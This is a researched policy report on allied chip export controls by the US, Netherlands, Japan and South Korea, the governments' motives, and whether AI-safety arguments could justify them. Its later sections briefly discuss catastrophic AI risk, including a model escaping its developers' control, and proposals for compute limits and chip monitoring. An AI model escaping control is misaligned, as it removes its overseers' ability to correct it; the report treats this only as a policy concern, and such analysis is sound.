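# Could AI safety arguments hold allied chip export controls together?

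## What are the allied chip controls, and what does each country contribute?

Allied chip controls are the export restrictions that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan apply to advanced chips, memory and chipmaking equipment, along with the American rules that bind South Korean firms. Their main target is China. In October 2022 the US government set out to keep Chinese companies from buying or making the chips used for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), then pressed its allies to follow. Another argument for restricting chips is that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe no matter who builds it. Whether that argument could help keep the allies together depends partly on what each restricts now, and they restrict quite different things by different legal means.

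### Who makes an AI chip

An AI chip goes through three stages: design, fabrication (building the circuits on a silicon wafer), and assembly and testing. No single country does all three. The consultancy Accenture has estimated that the inputs to a typical chip may cross borders 70 times or more, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

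American firms, Nvidia above all, design the leading AI chips. TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, makes most of them. A chip factory, or fab, builds a circuit in layers. For each layer, machines deposit a thin film, print a pattern on it with light, etch away the unwanted parts and measure the result. US companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are strong in depositing, etching and measuring. In early 2023, CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* described American equipment as essential to nearly every Chinese fab.

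Dutch and Japanese firms dominate lithography, the printing step in chipmaking, and held more than 99 percent of the world market for the main machines in 2019. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?* reports that ASML has built 340 EUV machines and that the company says none is in China. It also reports that the US commerce secretary suspects otherwise but has made no evidence public.

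Deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography is one step below EUV. Its best version, immersion DUV, puts a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Fabs bought these machines for chips that are now a few generations old, but Chinese engineers have also made advanced chips on them by exposing each wafer several times, at higher cost and with more waste. Huawei's Ascend AI chips come from this process, and more than 300 DUV machines are thought to be running in Chinese fabs, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Because the older machines can make advanced chips, much of the allies' quarrel is about them rather than EUV, which was settled early.

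Japan also makes lithography machines, through Nikon, and dominates the tools that apply and develop the light-sensitive coating on a wafer. It supplies very pure materials too, such as dichlorosilane, which fabs use to lay down silicon films. Japan is the leading producer of the ultrapure grade, according to *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports* (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026).

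South Korea contributes high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is a stack of memory chips. An AI processor can only calculate as fast as data reaches it, so manufacturers place HBM right beside it. The Korean firms SK hynix and Samsung Electronics make most of the world's HBM.

A chokepoint is a step in the chip supply chain with very few suppliers and no quick substitute. The United States controls several, but not enough to act alone for long. CSIS judged in 2023 that China would probably need decades to replace American tools by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

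### Five ways to restrict an export

Most export controls require the exporter to get a licence from its government before shipping. They differ in what triggers that requirement. The table is based on CSIS's survey of allied law as it stood in early 2025.

| Kind of control | What triggers it | A chip example | Do the allies have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By list | The item itself | The Dutch licence requirement for immersion DUV machines | Yes |
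| By end user | Who will receive the item | The US Entity List, which includes Huawei, SMIC and YMTC | Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have narrower powers; the EU must use sanctions instead |
| By end use ("catch-all") | What the buyer will do with an unlisted item | The US requirement for any tool bound for a Chinese fab that makes advanced chips | Only for weapons of mass destruction and some military uses, with the EU a possible exception |
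| On services | Help from a person or company | The US rule against Americans supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence | Only for weapons of mass destruction |
| Extraterritorial | US technology in, or behind, a foreign-made item | The US Foreign Direct Product Rule, applied to Korean HBM | No meaningful equivalent |

SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory), is an example of how an end-use control works. The industry labels generations of logic chips in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. Under the October 2022 rules, SMIC's 28-nanometre fabs could still buy American general-purpose tools, but its 14-nanometre fab would almost certainly be refused the same tools.

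The Korean case depends on extraterritorial controls. A list control normally covers only exports from the country that wrote it. When Japan put licence requirements on hydrogen fluoride and other chipmaking chemicals going to South Korea in 2019, Japanese firms moved production to their subsidiaries inside South Korea, according to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites. The US Foreign Direct Product Rule prevents this kind of workaround by also covering goods made abroad with American technology. Its December 2024 version covers foreign chipmaking equipment that contains any US-origin chip, and it counts chips made on American machines as US-origin. CSIS reads that definition as covering effectively every chip in the world.

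Similar controls can also work differently because governments review license applications differently. The US Commerce Department reviews applications to send advanced tools to Chinese-owned fabs with a "presumption of denial", which amounts to a ban. The Dutch government decides case by case. Japan did not adopt a presumption of denial either, according to a July 2023 Reuters report cited by CSIS.

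### How the rules built up

The first allied restriction came in 2019, three years before the American package. Under heavy US pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute. It has not licensed any since, so Chinese fabs turned to DUV machines.

On 7 October 2022 the United States moved alone. It stopped sales of high-end AI chips to anyone operating in China, required licences for 11 types of tool that only advanced fabs need, and set thresholds for what counts as advanced production:

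- logic chips at 16 nanometres or below;
- working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or below;
- storage memory (NAND) with 128 layers or more.

A US official conceded to Reuters at the time that these controls would lose effect if other countries did not join.

The Netherlands and Japan joined the United States in late January 2023 in a deal whose terms the three governments did not disclose. Some officials told CSIS that it was better described as an "understanding." CSIS's sources confirmed two elements: the allies would restrict exports of advanced lithography equipment to China, and they would not supply the tools that American companies had stopped selling there.

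Turning this into law took months, and Chinese buyers used the time to buy more equipment. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a Financial Times analysis of customs data cited by CSIS. Most of the equipment came from the Netherlands and Japan.

Japan's rule on 23 types of chipmaking equipment took effect on 23 July 2023, according to Nagasaki University's notice to its exporters, *METI announces amendment of Export Control Law* (2023). The Dutch rule followed on 1 September and covered ASML's more advanced immersion machines, the NXT:2000 series and up. That autumn the United States, acting alone, began restricting two older ASML models, the 1970i and 1980i, on the ground that they contain American parts. According to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju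 čipova*, a Croatian summary of Reuters reporting, Dutch members of parliament asked what this meant for their country's sovereignty, and ASML struggled to obtain licences from both governments. In September 2024 the Dutch government put both models under its own licensing and copied the relevant American wording. This expansion of the Dutch controls was therefore partly a transfer of authority from the United States, which was already restricting both models.

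The last large American package in this sequence came in December 2024. It added 140 companies to the Entity List and restricted HBM for the first time. It also controlled 24 more types of equipment and applied the Foreign Direct Product Rule to HBM and equipment, as Asia Business Daily's *'US Export Control Emergency' Semiconductor Equipment Industry, "Government Please Take Active Role* reported from a meeting of worried Korean suppliers.

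### What the Netherlands and Japan restrict today

The Dutch list now covers EUV, immersion DUV and, since 1 April 2025, certain measuring and inspection equipment and a few other technologies. The Dutch government wrote in its notice *Klever* that the 2025 addition covers "only a very limited number" of goods.

The Dutch national measure names no country and applies to every destination outside the EU. The government stresses that it "is not an export ban" (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024). In practice, though, the licensing restricts sales to China. In January 2024 ASML executives told investors that they did not expect to get any licences that year to ship the NXT:2000 and higher models there (quoted in Mint, *US-China tech war*). Still, DUV-related exports to China made up about a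 third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and The Economist reports that most of the older DUV tools remain outside the controls.

Japan has restricted exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment since 2023 and more than a dozen other semiconductor-related items since 3 April 2025, according to Global Times' *Japanese chip equipment sales to China fall 10%, as curbs ‘backfire’*. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and hostile to the policy, but it has no obvious reason to get the date wrong.

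The Netherlands and Japan have both built their chip controls on lists of controlled items. Kevin Wolf, a former US export control official, told the Senate in February 2023 that this approach left three gaps. The deal with the United States put no limits on Dutch or Japanese citizens who help Chinese fabs make advanced chips, created no allied version of the US Entity List, and did nothing specific about China's efforts to build its own chipmaking machines. Dutch and Japanese firms could therefore still sell China goods and services that their American competitors could not.

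Servicing is now the most important part of this gap, and the sources conflict on it. Lithography machines need constant maintenance, so a government that controls servicing can limit the use of machines sold years ago. In September 2024 the Dutch foreign ministry said that ASML needs a licence to send spare parts and software updates for machines in China that have since come under restriction, according to Reuters' *ASML needs licence to service some equipment in China*. But *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, a June 2026 ChinaTalk newsletter analysis, states that the Netherlands and Japan both let their companies service equipment in Chinese fabs, even if they could not sell the same equipment today.

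The two accounts are compatible if the Dutch government has been granting the licences. An engineer's labour may also need no licence when no controlled part or software is supplied, since CSIS found that no ally controls services for advanced chip production as such. This is an inference, because neither source describes actual licensing decisions. But sponsors of the MATCH Act, a bill pending in the US Congress, want to end the servicing of machines in China, which suggests that it hasn't already stopped. Dutch servicing therefore probably continues, with a licence needed for parts and software on restricted machines. The evidence for Japan is thinner, and it points to servicing without much hindrance.

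### South Korea, bound mostly from Washington

The Dutch and Japanese governments wrote their own rules, whether or not they were pressured to. But the restrictions that matter most to South Korea's chip firms are American. The Foreign Direct Product Rule covers HBM that SK hynix or Samsung ships from Korea to China, as well as Korean chipmaking tools. CSIS noted that South Korea might win an exemption if it adopted controls equivalent to the US ones.

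Seoul has since moved some way in that direction. On 28 February 2025 it added 21 items, including AI chips and quantum computers, to its list of "strategic items", the goods and technologies that need an export licence. The industry ministry said few Korean companies export such things, according to the Korean broadcaster SBS's report *양자컴퓨터·3D 프린팅 등 21종 수출 통제 전략물자 추가*. A larger revision on 1 September 2026 made about 80 updates drawn from the multilateral export control regimes, covering advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment among other items, according to the law firm Yulchon's note *Korea’s Revised Export Control Of Strategic Items* (2026). Exporters must now also verify the buyer, the end user and the intended use before they apply for a licence. Since 22 October 2026 the government has also had wider power to restrict trade on national security grounds, according to SBS's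 *국가안보·정보 보호 위협하는 물품 22일부터 수출입 막힌다*. It's unclear whether these changes bring Korea's rules close enough to the American ones to earn the exemption.

American leverage is greatest over the factories that Korean firms own in China. Samsung makes 35 to 40 percent of its NAND in Xi'an, while SK hynix makes roughly 40 percent of its DRAM in Wuxi and 20 percent of its NAND in Dalian, according to RCR Wireless' *US mulls conditional chip approvals for Korean firms* (2025). These plants make general-purpose memory and no HBM, but they run on American equipment, and Washington has repeatedly changed the terms for obtaining it. After October 2022 it gave the companies one-year authorisations. In October 2023 it made the plants "validated end users", which let them import tools without separate licences. In August 2025 it announced that it would withdraw that status, which it estimated could lead to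 up to 1,000 licence applications a year. In December it settled on yearly approvals instead, for which each company submits a plan of the equipment it needs, according to Yonhap's *U.S. reportedly eases chip equipment export restriction for Samsung, SK hynix plants* (2025).

The yearly licensing system lets the plants keep running but not expand. The Standard's *SK Hynix conditions new US factory on more US chip equipment exports* reports that the 2026 licence for Dalian capped the quantity of equipment. SK hynix now wants to fill empty clean-room space there, and it has tied the request to an investment Washington wants, a plan by its subsidiary Solidigm to build two NAND plants in New York State for about $45 billion. In late October 2026, Commerce Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler still refused to let more American tools go to Dalian for expansion or upgrades, though his department had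 not formally denied the licence. The Korea Times' *SK hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) reported in early November that the company was also still negotiating its 2027 licence for maintaining the plant.

The latest American rule affects work that Korean firms do at home for customers from third countries. The US government presumes that any logic chip made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below is a restricted AI chip unless someone shows otherwise. A foundry (a fab that makes chips to other firms' designs) could rebut this through its own checks, or an approved packaging company could verify that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, the basic threshold. To stop Chinese buyers from ordering AI chips through shell companies, an interim rule of November 2026 closes both routes for designers based in, or owned from, countries of concern such as China and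 Russia, and also for designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. These designers can now rebut the presumption only by getting approval from the US government themselves. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reports for a Korean trade newspaper that six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean, including Samsung.

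## Why did the Dutch, Japanese and Korean governments take part?

Four motives could explain why these governments accepted controls that reduced their own firms' sales. They may fear what China's armed forces would do with better chips, want to keep the United States as an ally, fear American penalties, or want to protect a national lead in technology. The mix matters because each motive would fade under different conditions. A government that fears Chinese weapons has a reason to keep its controls even if the United States loses interest, but if it acts only to avoid penalties, it has no reason to continue once that threat ends.

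The Dutch government's role is the most thoroughly documented of the three, because members of parliament have questioned ministers about ASML in writing for years and a newspaper obtained an internal memo.

### The Dutch decision on EUV machines

The Dutch government licensed one sale of an EUV machine to China before 2019, but changed course after what 9DASHLINE's *ASML, China, and Dutch national security interests* calls an "intensive campaign" by the first Trump administration. In June 2019 ASML applied for a licence to ship a machine to an unnamed Chinese customer. WorldECR's *US puts pressure on Netherlands to block ‘sensitive technology’ exports to China* (2020) reported that ASML was still waiting in January 2020, while American officials lobbied the Dutch government to refuse and Chinese officials lobbied it to agree. Since the government approved a sale before the American campaign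 and blocked one after it, American pressure very probably caused the change.

Dutch defence officials had their own worries, though. In 2020 the Defence Ministry advised the foreign ministry not to let any EUV machine go to China, according to a memo that the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad obtained through a freedom of information request (Euronews, 2023). The officials wrote that exporting the machines would make it much more likely that a NATO country would one day have to defend itself against "independently produced weapons systems", by which they presumably meant weapons with chips that China had made for itself. They added that the United States, "our most important strategic security partner", had made an "urgent appeal" to the Netherlands not to export the technology.

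An internal memo is better evidence of what officials believed than a press release, and this one puts weapons ahead of the American appeal. But the ministry whose job is to worry about weapons wrote it, after the American lobbying had begun. The memo shows that the military argument had real support inside the government, but not that the argument would have won without American lobbying.

### Three goals and no named country

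On 18 December 2020 the Dutch cabinet adopted a framework for judging exports of chip technology. It informed parliament in confidence that day and described the framework in a public letter two years later, which appears in the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2022), the lower house's file on arms exports. Trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher repeated the framework's goals on 8 March 2023, when she announced that the Netherlands would restrict advanced DUV machines. Her letter, in the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), takes national and international security as the starting point and gives three goals:

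- to keep Dutch goods from contributing to unwanted uses, such as military deployment or weapons of mass destruction;
- to avoid unwanted strategic dependence in the long term;
- to preserve Dutch technological leadership.

In the 2022 version, the goal of technological leadership also included "western standards". Schreinemacher dropped those words in 2023 without explanation.

The Dutch cabinet had its framework almost two years before the US package of October 2022, so it did not take its reasons from that package. Yet for more than two years the framework led to no Dutch licence requirement for DUV machines. As late as 20 December 2022, Schreinemacher and the foreign minister told parliament that there was no change of policy, in a reply to Hammelburg, Sjoerdsma and colleagues (2022) in *Vragen van de leden Hammelburg en Sjoerdsma (beiden D66)*. The deal with Washington and Tokyo came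 about five weeks later.

The South China Morning Post's *Dutch minister says can’t blindly follow US diktat* reported a late 2022 interview in which Schreinemacher said the Netherlands would not copy the American measures "one-to-one" and would make its own assessment. In her letter of March 2023, she was slightly more open about outside influence, writing that talks with "international partners" had also shown the need for new controls.

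The letter does not name China. Derk Jan Eppink, a member of parliament for the right-wing party JA21, asked why, and Schreinemacher answered that Dutch export control policy is "country-neutral" (Eppink and Schreinemacher, 2023, *Vragen van het lid Eppink (JA21)*). But she added that officials consider the country of destination when they judge each licence application, along with the product, its possible uses and the end user.

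Her successor, Geoffrey van Leeuwen, wrote in February 2024 that the measure was country-neutral and did not specifically target China (Zeedijk and Van Leeuwen 2024, *Vragen van het lid Zeedijk (Nieuw Sociaal Contract)*). In the same answers he cited Dutch military intelligence, which had reported that China was looking abroad for expertise to develop its own military technology, including Dutch knowledge of lithography. The government clearly had China in mind, but neutral wording probably made the policy easier to defend in Beijing, where the Dutch wanted to stay on good terms. In April 2023 Schreinemacher told parliament that the government was discussing the measures with China and that the Chinese market would remain an important source of income for Dutch firms (Schreinemacher 2023, *China*).

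Reinette Klever, the next trade minister, also cited security. When she extended the controls to two older ASML models in September 2024, she said that technological advances had raised the risk of exporting them, "especially in the current geopolitical context". Her explanatory note in the official gazette, Staatscourant's *wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024), refers to chips for "certain advanced military applications". When she added measuring and inspection tools to the controls in January 2025, she said in the Government of the Netherlands announcement that it was important "to maintain control over who gains possession of what technology". The accompanying note, in Staatscourant's *wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2025), again refers to unwanted military use.

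A wish for Dutch control over ASML's exports explains the 2024 decision at least as well as security does. The United States already restricted both models, so the new rule mainly moved their licensing to the Dutch government, as ASML (2024) confirmed that day. Klever did not mention this in her public statement or her note in the gazette. Both motives favoured the same decision, so it can't show which mattered more.

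### American pressure and its limits

Dutch ministers have refused to say what Washington asked of them or offered. Van Leeuwen would not tell parliament whether the Americans had requested the withdrawal of ASML licences. Klever would not say whether they had promised anything in return for the 2024 extension. Each either cited the confidentiality of talks with partners or declined to comment on them.

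American officials have spoken more openly. *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that in June 2025 Commerce Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler threatened to act unilaterally if countries including the Netherlands and Japan did not cooperate. He complained of "backfilling", where allied firms sell China what American firms are no longer allowed to. The MATCH Act, which members of Congress proposed in April 2026, would go further by creating ways to coerce allies into withholding more equipment.

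These threats have met resistance. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, who questioned ministers about the controls as a member of parliament in 2022, was trade minister by 2026. On a visit to Washington, he told reporters that the two countries shared the goal of keeping sensitive technology out of dangerous hands, but he objected to parts of the bill that seemed to give the United States control over Dutch decisions, according to The Standard's *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*. When a member of parliament asked in June 2026 whether the cabinet agreed that unproven allegations or foreign pressure must not steer Dutch export controls, Sjoerdsma (2026) answered only "Yes" in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*.

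The Dutch fear of Chinese military use seems genuine, but American pressure largely decided when the government acted and how far it went. Without that pressure, the Netherlands would probably still control some chip tools, but fewer of them, and it would have started later. It is harder to tell how much of the American influence came from loyalty to an ally and how much from fear of penalties. The 2020 memo appeals to the alliance. Since autumn 2023, when Washington claimed the right to license ASML machines with American parts, the Dutch have had a more practical reason to act, because Washington may write the rules for ASML if they don't.

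### Is the security case a cover for commerce?

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in September 2024 that the American campaign against its sales to China had become more "economically motivated". According to Evertiq's *China ‘dissatisfied’ with Dutch controls on ASML chipmaking tools*, he added that it was "getting harder and harder" to argue that national security was the reason. NL Times reported these remarks alongside Klever's reply that she was acting "for our security".

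Fouquet has an obvious interest in this view because the company he runs loses the sales. But Laurens Dassen, a member of parliament for the pro-European party Volt, put a more specific version to Klever. He argued that Chinese firms could make advanced chips on older ASML machines only with very advanced American etching tools. American firms had kept selling China those tools after Washington pressed the Dutch to block EUV. Washington did not restrict the tools until October 2022, and Dassen said it did so because Dutch companies had demanded equal treatment.

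If Dassen is right, the United States asked an ally to give up sales in the name of security while its own firms kept selling. Klever neither confirmed nor disputed his account. She replied that the Netherlands shared its partners' concerns, wanted a level playing field and made its own decisions (Dassen and Klever, 2024, *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)*).

Schreinemacher had earlier rejected the commercial explanation more directly. After the American rules of autumn 2023 angered several Dutch parties, she told parliament that the United States had not acted from economic motives and was free to follow its own security analysis, according to Techzine's *Dutch government to question ASML export restrictions in Brussels*. The October 2022 package supports her, because a government that cared only about its firms' sales would hardly have restricted its own toolmakers first. Chinese buyers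 then spent heavily on Dutch and Japanese equipment until those governments had their own rules in place.

Still, Washington's case has included economic aims. Fischer (2023) explains in *Silicon Curtain*, a study from the Swiss university ETH Zurich, that American officials fear China's progress could weaken the United States militarily and economically. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in December 2023 that America was a couple of years ahead of China in AI and chip design. "No way are we going to let them catch up," she added, in remarks that CSIS quotes.

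The Dutch government is open about its economic aim too, since technological leadership is one of its three goals. A cabinet letter of May 2025, in the Tweede Kamer's *Innovatiebeleid* (2025), calls that leadership crucial for strategic autonomy, resilience, military advantage and the country's ability to earn its living. It urges the Netherlands and Europe to create more "control points", parts of the supply chain where they lead the world and others depend on them. On this view ASML's lead is both a security asset and a commercial one, so the two motives are hard to separate. For individual licences, however, Klever told Dassen that security interests decide. She said the government keeps an eye on business interests such as a level playing field, but the commercial effect of a single refusal plays no role.

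Protecting a technological lead is also an uncertain reason for export controls. Dassen suggested that withholding lithography machines would force China to develop its own, and that Europe would then lose one of its few sources of leverage over Beijing. Klever replied that she took note of his view, and stressed that the measure was country-neutral and not an export ban. The effect of controls on ASML's lead depends on whether Chinese engineers would learn more from buying its machines or from having to do without them, so a government that sincerely wanted to protect that lead could still decide to sell.

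### Japan

The South China Morning Post reported in late 2022 that Japan, like the Netherlands, shared many American security concerns but also wanted to keep China as a major market. Fischer, writing in early 2023, found both governments reluctant to simply give in to pressure from Washington and copy its controls.

Japan's conduct fits this description. It acted only after the American package and the three-way deal, and it reportedly did not adopt the American presumption that licences for China should be refused. Kessler's 2025 threat also covered Japan, so at least one senior American official doubted that Tokyo would do everything Washington wanted without pressure. American pressure therefore explains Japan's timing about as well as it explains the Netherlands'. It is less certain how much Tokyo would have done alone, because the evidence comes from outside reports and Japan's conduct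 rather than from internal papers like the Dutch memo.

### South Korea

South Korea's motives have to be inferred mainly from its incentives, because American rules bound its firms before its government had made much of a choice. Those rules already cover Korean high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so Korean controls on the same memory would keep little more from China. Adopting them might, however, win Korean firms an exemption from the American rules.

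Copying the American controls would also be risky. CSIS notes that Chinese officials have repeatedly threatened countries that considered joining them. Samsung and SK hynix have large plants in China that depend on yearly American licences. Seoul thus has strong reasons both to stay on good terms with Washington and to avoid openly joining a campaign against China, so one would expect it to align only partially.

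A lack of legal power probably does not explain the whole gap. CSIS surveyed allied law and concluded that allies can generally introduce some controls of their own, and that enforcement capacity and willingness also matter. Raimondo evidently did not count on allies being willing. In December 2024, according to CSIS, she said that whenever she set rules she had to "make damn sure" that Japanese, Korean and European suppliers would not sell China the same goods.

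South Korea has since extended its own list, but it took the roughly 80 updates of September 2026 from the multilateral export control regimes. The government can therefore present them as routine updates to lists it had already agreed to, whatever their value in Washington. Protecting a technological lead may also play a part. Korean memory makers stand to gain if American controls slow Chinese competitors such as YMTC, though the same controls limit their own plants in China.

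Korea's dependence on American licences is its best-supported motive for taking part. Korean officials may also fear China's military, but the policy would look much the same if they didn't.

### AI in the official reasons

Fear of a Chinese army with better computers is different from fear of catastrophic AI. Armed forces use military AI deliberately, for instance to analyse intelligence or guide weapons, and the danger is that an opponent's system works well. Catastrophic AI risk covers a model that helps a small group kill on a mass scale, and a model that escapes its developers' control. An ally's laboratory could build either kind of model.

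The main Dutch documents contain neither catastrophic version of the argument. The table covers the two letters on the export control framework, the 2025 cabinet letter and the chip rule, Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), including its explanatory note of June 2023.

| Dutch document | Dangers it names | Where AI appears |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to the Tweede Kamer, December 2022 | Military use, weapons of mass destruction, strategic dependence, loss of technological lead | Once, in a description of the American rules |
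| Letter to the Tweede Kamer, March 2023 | The same | Nowhere |
| Rule in the Staatscourant, June 2023 | Advanced weapons, weapons of mass destruction, other long-term effects on security | Nowhere |
| Amendment in the Staatscourant, September 2024 | Advanced military applications | Nowhere |
| Amendment in the Staatscourant, January 2025 | Advanced military applications, other unwanted end use | Nowhere |
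| Letter to the Tweede Kamer, May 2025 | Advanced military applications | Among the sectors that need chips |

The letters "AI" in the rule's technical annexes stand for aluminium. Schreinemacher, Van Leeuwen and Klever did not raise AI accidents, loss of control or catastrophic misuse of AI in their written answers to parliament either. These texts refer to advanced weapons in general and do not discuss military AI separately.

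Two phrases come closer to the catastrophic-risk argument. The government repeatedly mentions weapons of mass destruction, which are also central to the misuse version of that argument. But the Dutch concern is that advanced chips could be used to develop such weapons. The texts do not discuss an AI model that gives someone the knowledge to make one. The June 2023 note also warns that uncontrolled exports could have "other, significant implications" for the long-term security of the Netherlands and its allies, without explaining what they are. Those words could cover catastrophic AI, but nothing in the note suggests that they were meant to.

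The 2025 letter even conflicts with the loss-of-control version of the safety argument. According to the letter, the armed forces must have better technology than their opponent, and fast computing is decisive for this. A government with that aim wants its own side to keep advancing. Raimondo's promise not to let China catch up rests on the same assumption.

In its published explanations to parliament, the Dutch government has so far justified its chip controls without citing catastrophic AI risk. Concerns about AI could still have come up in private, including when the cabinet gave parliament some of its reasoning in confidence in December 2020 and December 2022. The Dutch record also doesn't show what Japanese or Korean officials wrote in their own rules and explanations.

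The Dutch government has left itself room to change the justification. Under the December 2022 letter, officials can change how they weigh the three goals over time. When Eppink asked how long the restrictions would last, Schreinemacher replied that the rule would have no end date but that a minister could always withdraw it if it was no longer needed.

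## What is the AI safety case for restricting chips, and how does it differ from the case against China?

The AI safety case is about the danger from AI models themselves, rather than the danger of chips in hostile weapons described in the Dutch documents, and most of it would still apply if China were friendly. Using it to justify an export control also takes more steps, because a catastrophe caused by software has to be connected to hardware that a few allied companies sell.

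### The argument in four premises

People who want to restrict chips for safety reasons disagree about whom to restrict, but they reason in much the same way:

1. Frontier training, the process of producing the most capable AI models of the day, needs very large amounts of computing on specialised chips.
2. Governments can count this hardware, and few companies make it.
3. Some uses of very capable AI, or a loss of control over it, would be catastrophic.
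4. A developer without enough chips can't train such a model, so restricting the supply lowers the risk.

On the first premise, Belfield's University of Cambridge paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) notes that GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computation to train as GPT-2. Belfield thought another 10,000-fold increase was possible by 2030, using tens of millions of top-end chips and as much electricity as the largest nuclear plants produce. Very few companies could pay for this.

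Governments can also act on computing early, whereas developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests can miss dangers nobody thought to test for, and therefore uses the amount of computing as a rough stand-in for risk.

To support the second premise, Belfield compares chips with nuclear technology. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. He and his co-authors estimated that the most advanced AI chips make up fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips. Chipmaking equipment also matters, because nobody can keep a full count of chips if a country outside the system builds its own advanced fabs.

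The third premise is the most disputed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of people at leading AI conferences. In it, 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. That is a large minority for such a grim forecast, but the respondents were giving opinions about systems that did not exist.

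The fourth premise is weaker in practice because developers can partly make up for missing chips. Better algorithms let them train an equally capable model with less computing. They can also use distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger one's answers. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that distillation lets Chinese firms partly get around the chip bans, according to *Anthropic propõe restrição à venda de chips à China* (2026). Belfield concedes that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if progress stopped depending on ever more computing. Chip controls are therefore more likely to delay developers than to stop them.

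None of the four premises settles who should go without chips. That depends on the kind of catastrophe one has in mind.

### Keeping dangerous capability from dangerous people

In the misuse version, the danger is that someone who wants to do mass harm gets help from a model, for instance in designing a pathogen. The remedy, as in weapons nonproliferation, is for governments to try to keep the capability away from such people.

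Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made a well-known case of this kind in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time. They want governments to track high-end AI chips and keep them from "rogue actors" such as terrorists. For rival great powers, they rely on deterrence. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, and that threat should discourage states from trying. They also want states to compete by using AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces, so their strategy combines the misuse version with a good deal of rivalry.

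The problem with the misuse version is that terrorists are not going to train frontier models. On Belfield's cost estimates, even start-ups and universities can't afford to. A terrorist group would instead steal a model or download an open one, which anyone can run on their own machines. In his July letter, Amodei wrote that open models may carry more risk than closed ones wherever they come from, because developers can hardly monitor them or keep safeguards in place.

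The misuse version of the safety case supports withholding chips from a country if its developers are likely to release dangerous models or let others steal them. Chinese firms publish capable open models, so the argument could apply to them, but it would apply equally to an American or French firm that did the same.

### Limiting every developer

The loss-of-control argument doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think developers are not on track to make AI reliably share human interests before they build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. If they are right, even a careful American laboratory could cause the same disaster as a careless Chinese one.

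Their draft agreement of November 2025 would halt progress towards superintelligence worldwide, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead it together. The main limits use FLOP, the number of basic calculations that go into training a model:

- below 10²² FLOP, developers could train freely;
- between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they would need approval and monitoring;
- above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody could train at all.

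The upper limit is about a twentieth of the computing used to train GPT-4, by Belfield's figure. The MIRI researchers estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the agreement would have banned training either. People could keep using existing models.

To enforce this, member governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones. They would also ban any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips, because counting them doesn't show how they are being used. The draft also restricts some AI research, since better algorithms would otherwise weaken the limits.

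This plan keeps export controls on chips and the inputs for making them, but would apply them to countries outside the agreement. China would be one of the agreement's two leaders. A Dutch licensing officer would presumably ask whether the buyer's country had joined and accepted monitoring. The draft also allows for seats on its governing council for states with "specific leverage over AI development", a description that fits the Netherlands.

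Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan gives up the American lead in AI and that the political will for it does not exist. Al Ramiah and colleagues make a similar proposal, a "Compute Pause Button" that includes production quotas for chips. The quotas would bind manufacturers such as TSMC and SK hynix regardless of who their customers were. Chip controls based on loss-of-control risk could therefore restrict allied companies far more than today's controls do.

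### Using chips to get an agreement

A third version, which Belfield develops most fully, treats access to chips as a reward for accepting oversight. He describes the American controls of October 2022 and the allied measures that followed as the beginnings of a "de facto non-proliferation regime" for advanced AI chips. He writes that their main aim is to limit what adversaries, particularly China, can buy or build, and he doesn't claim that governments designed them for AI safety.

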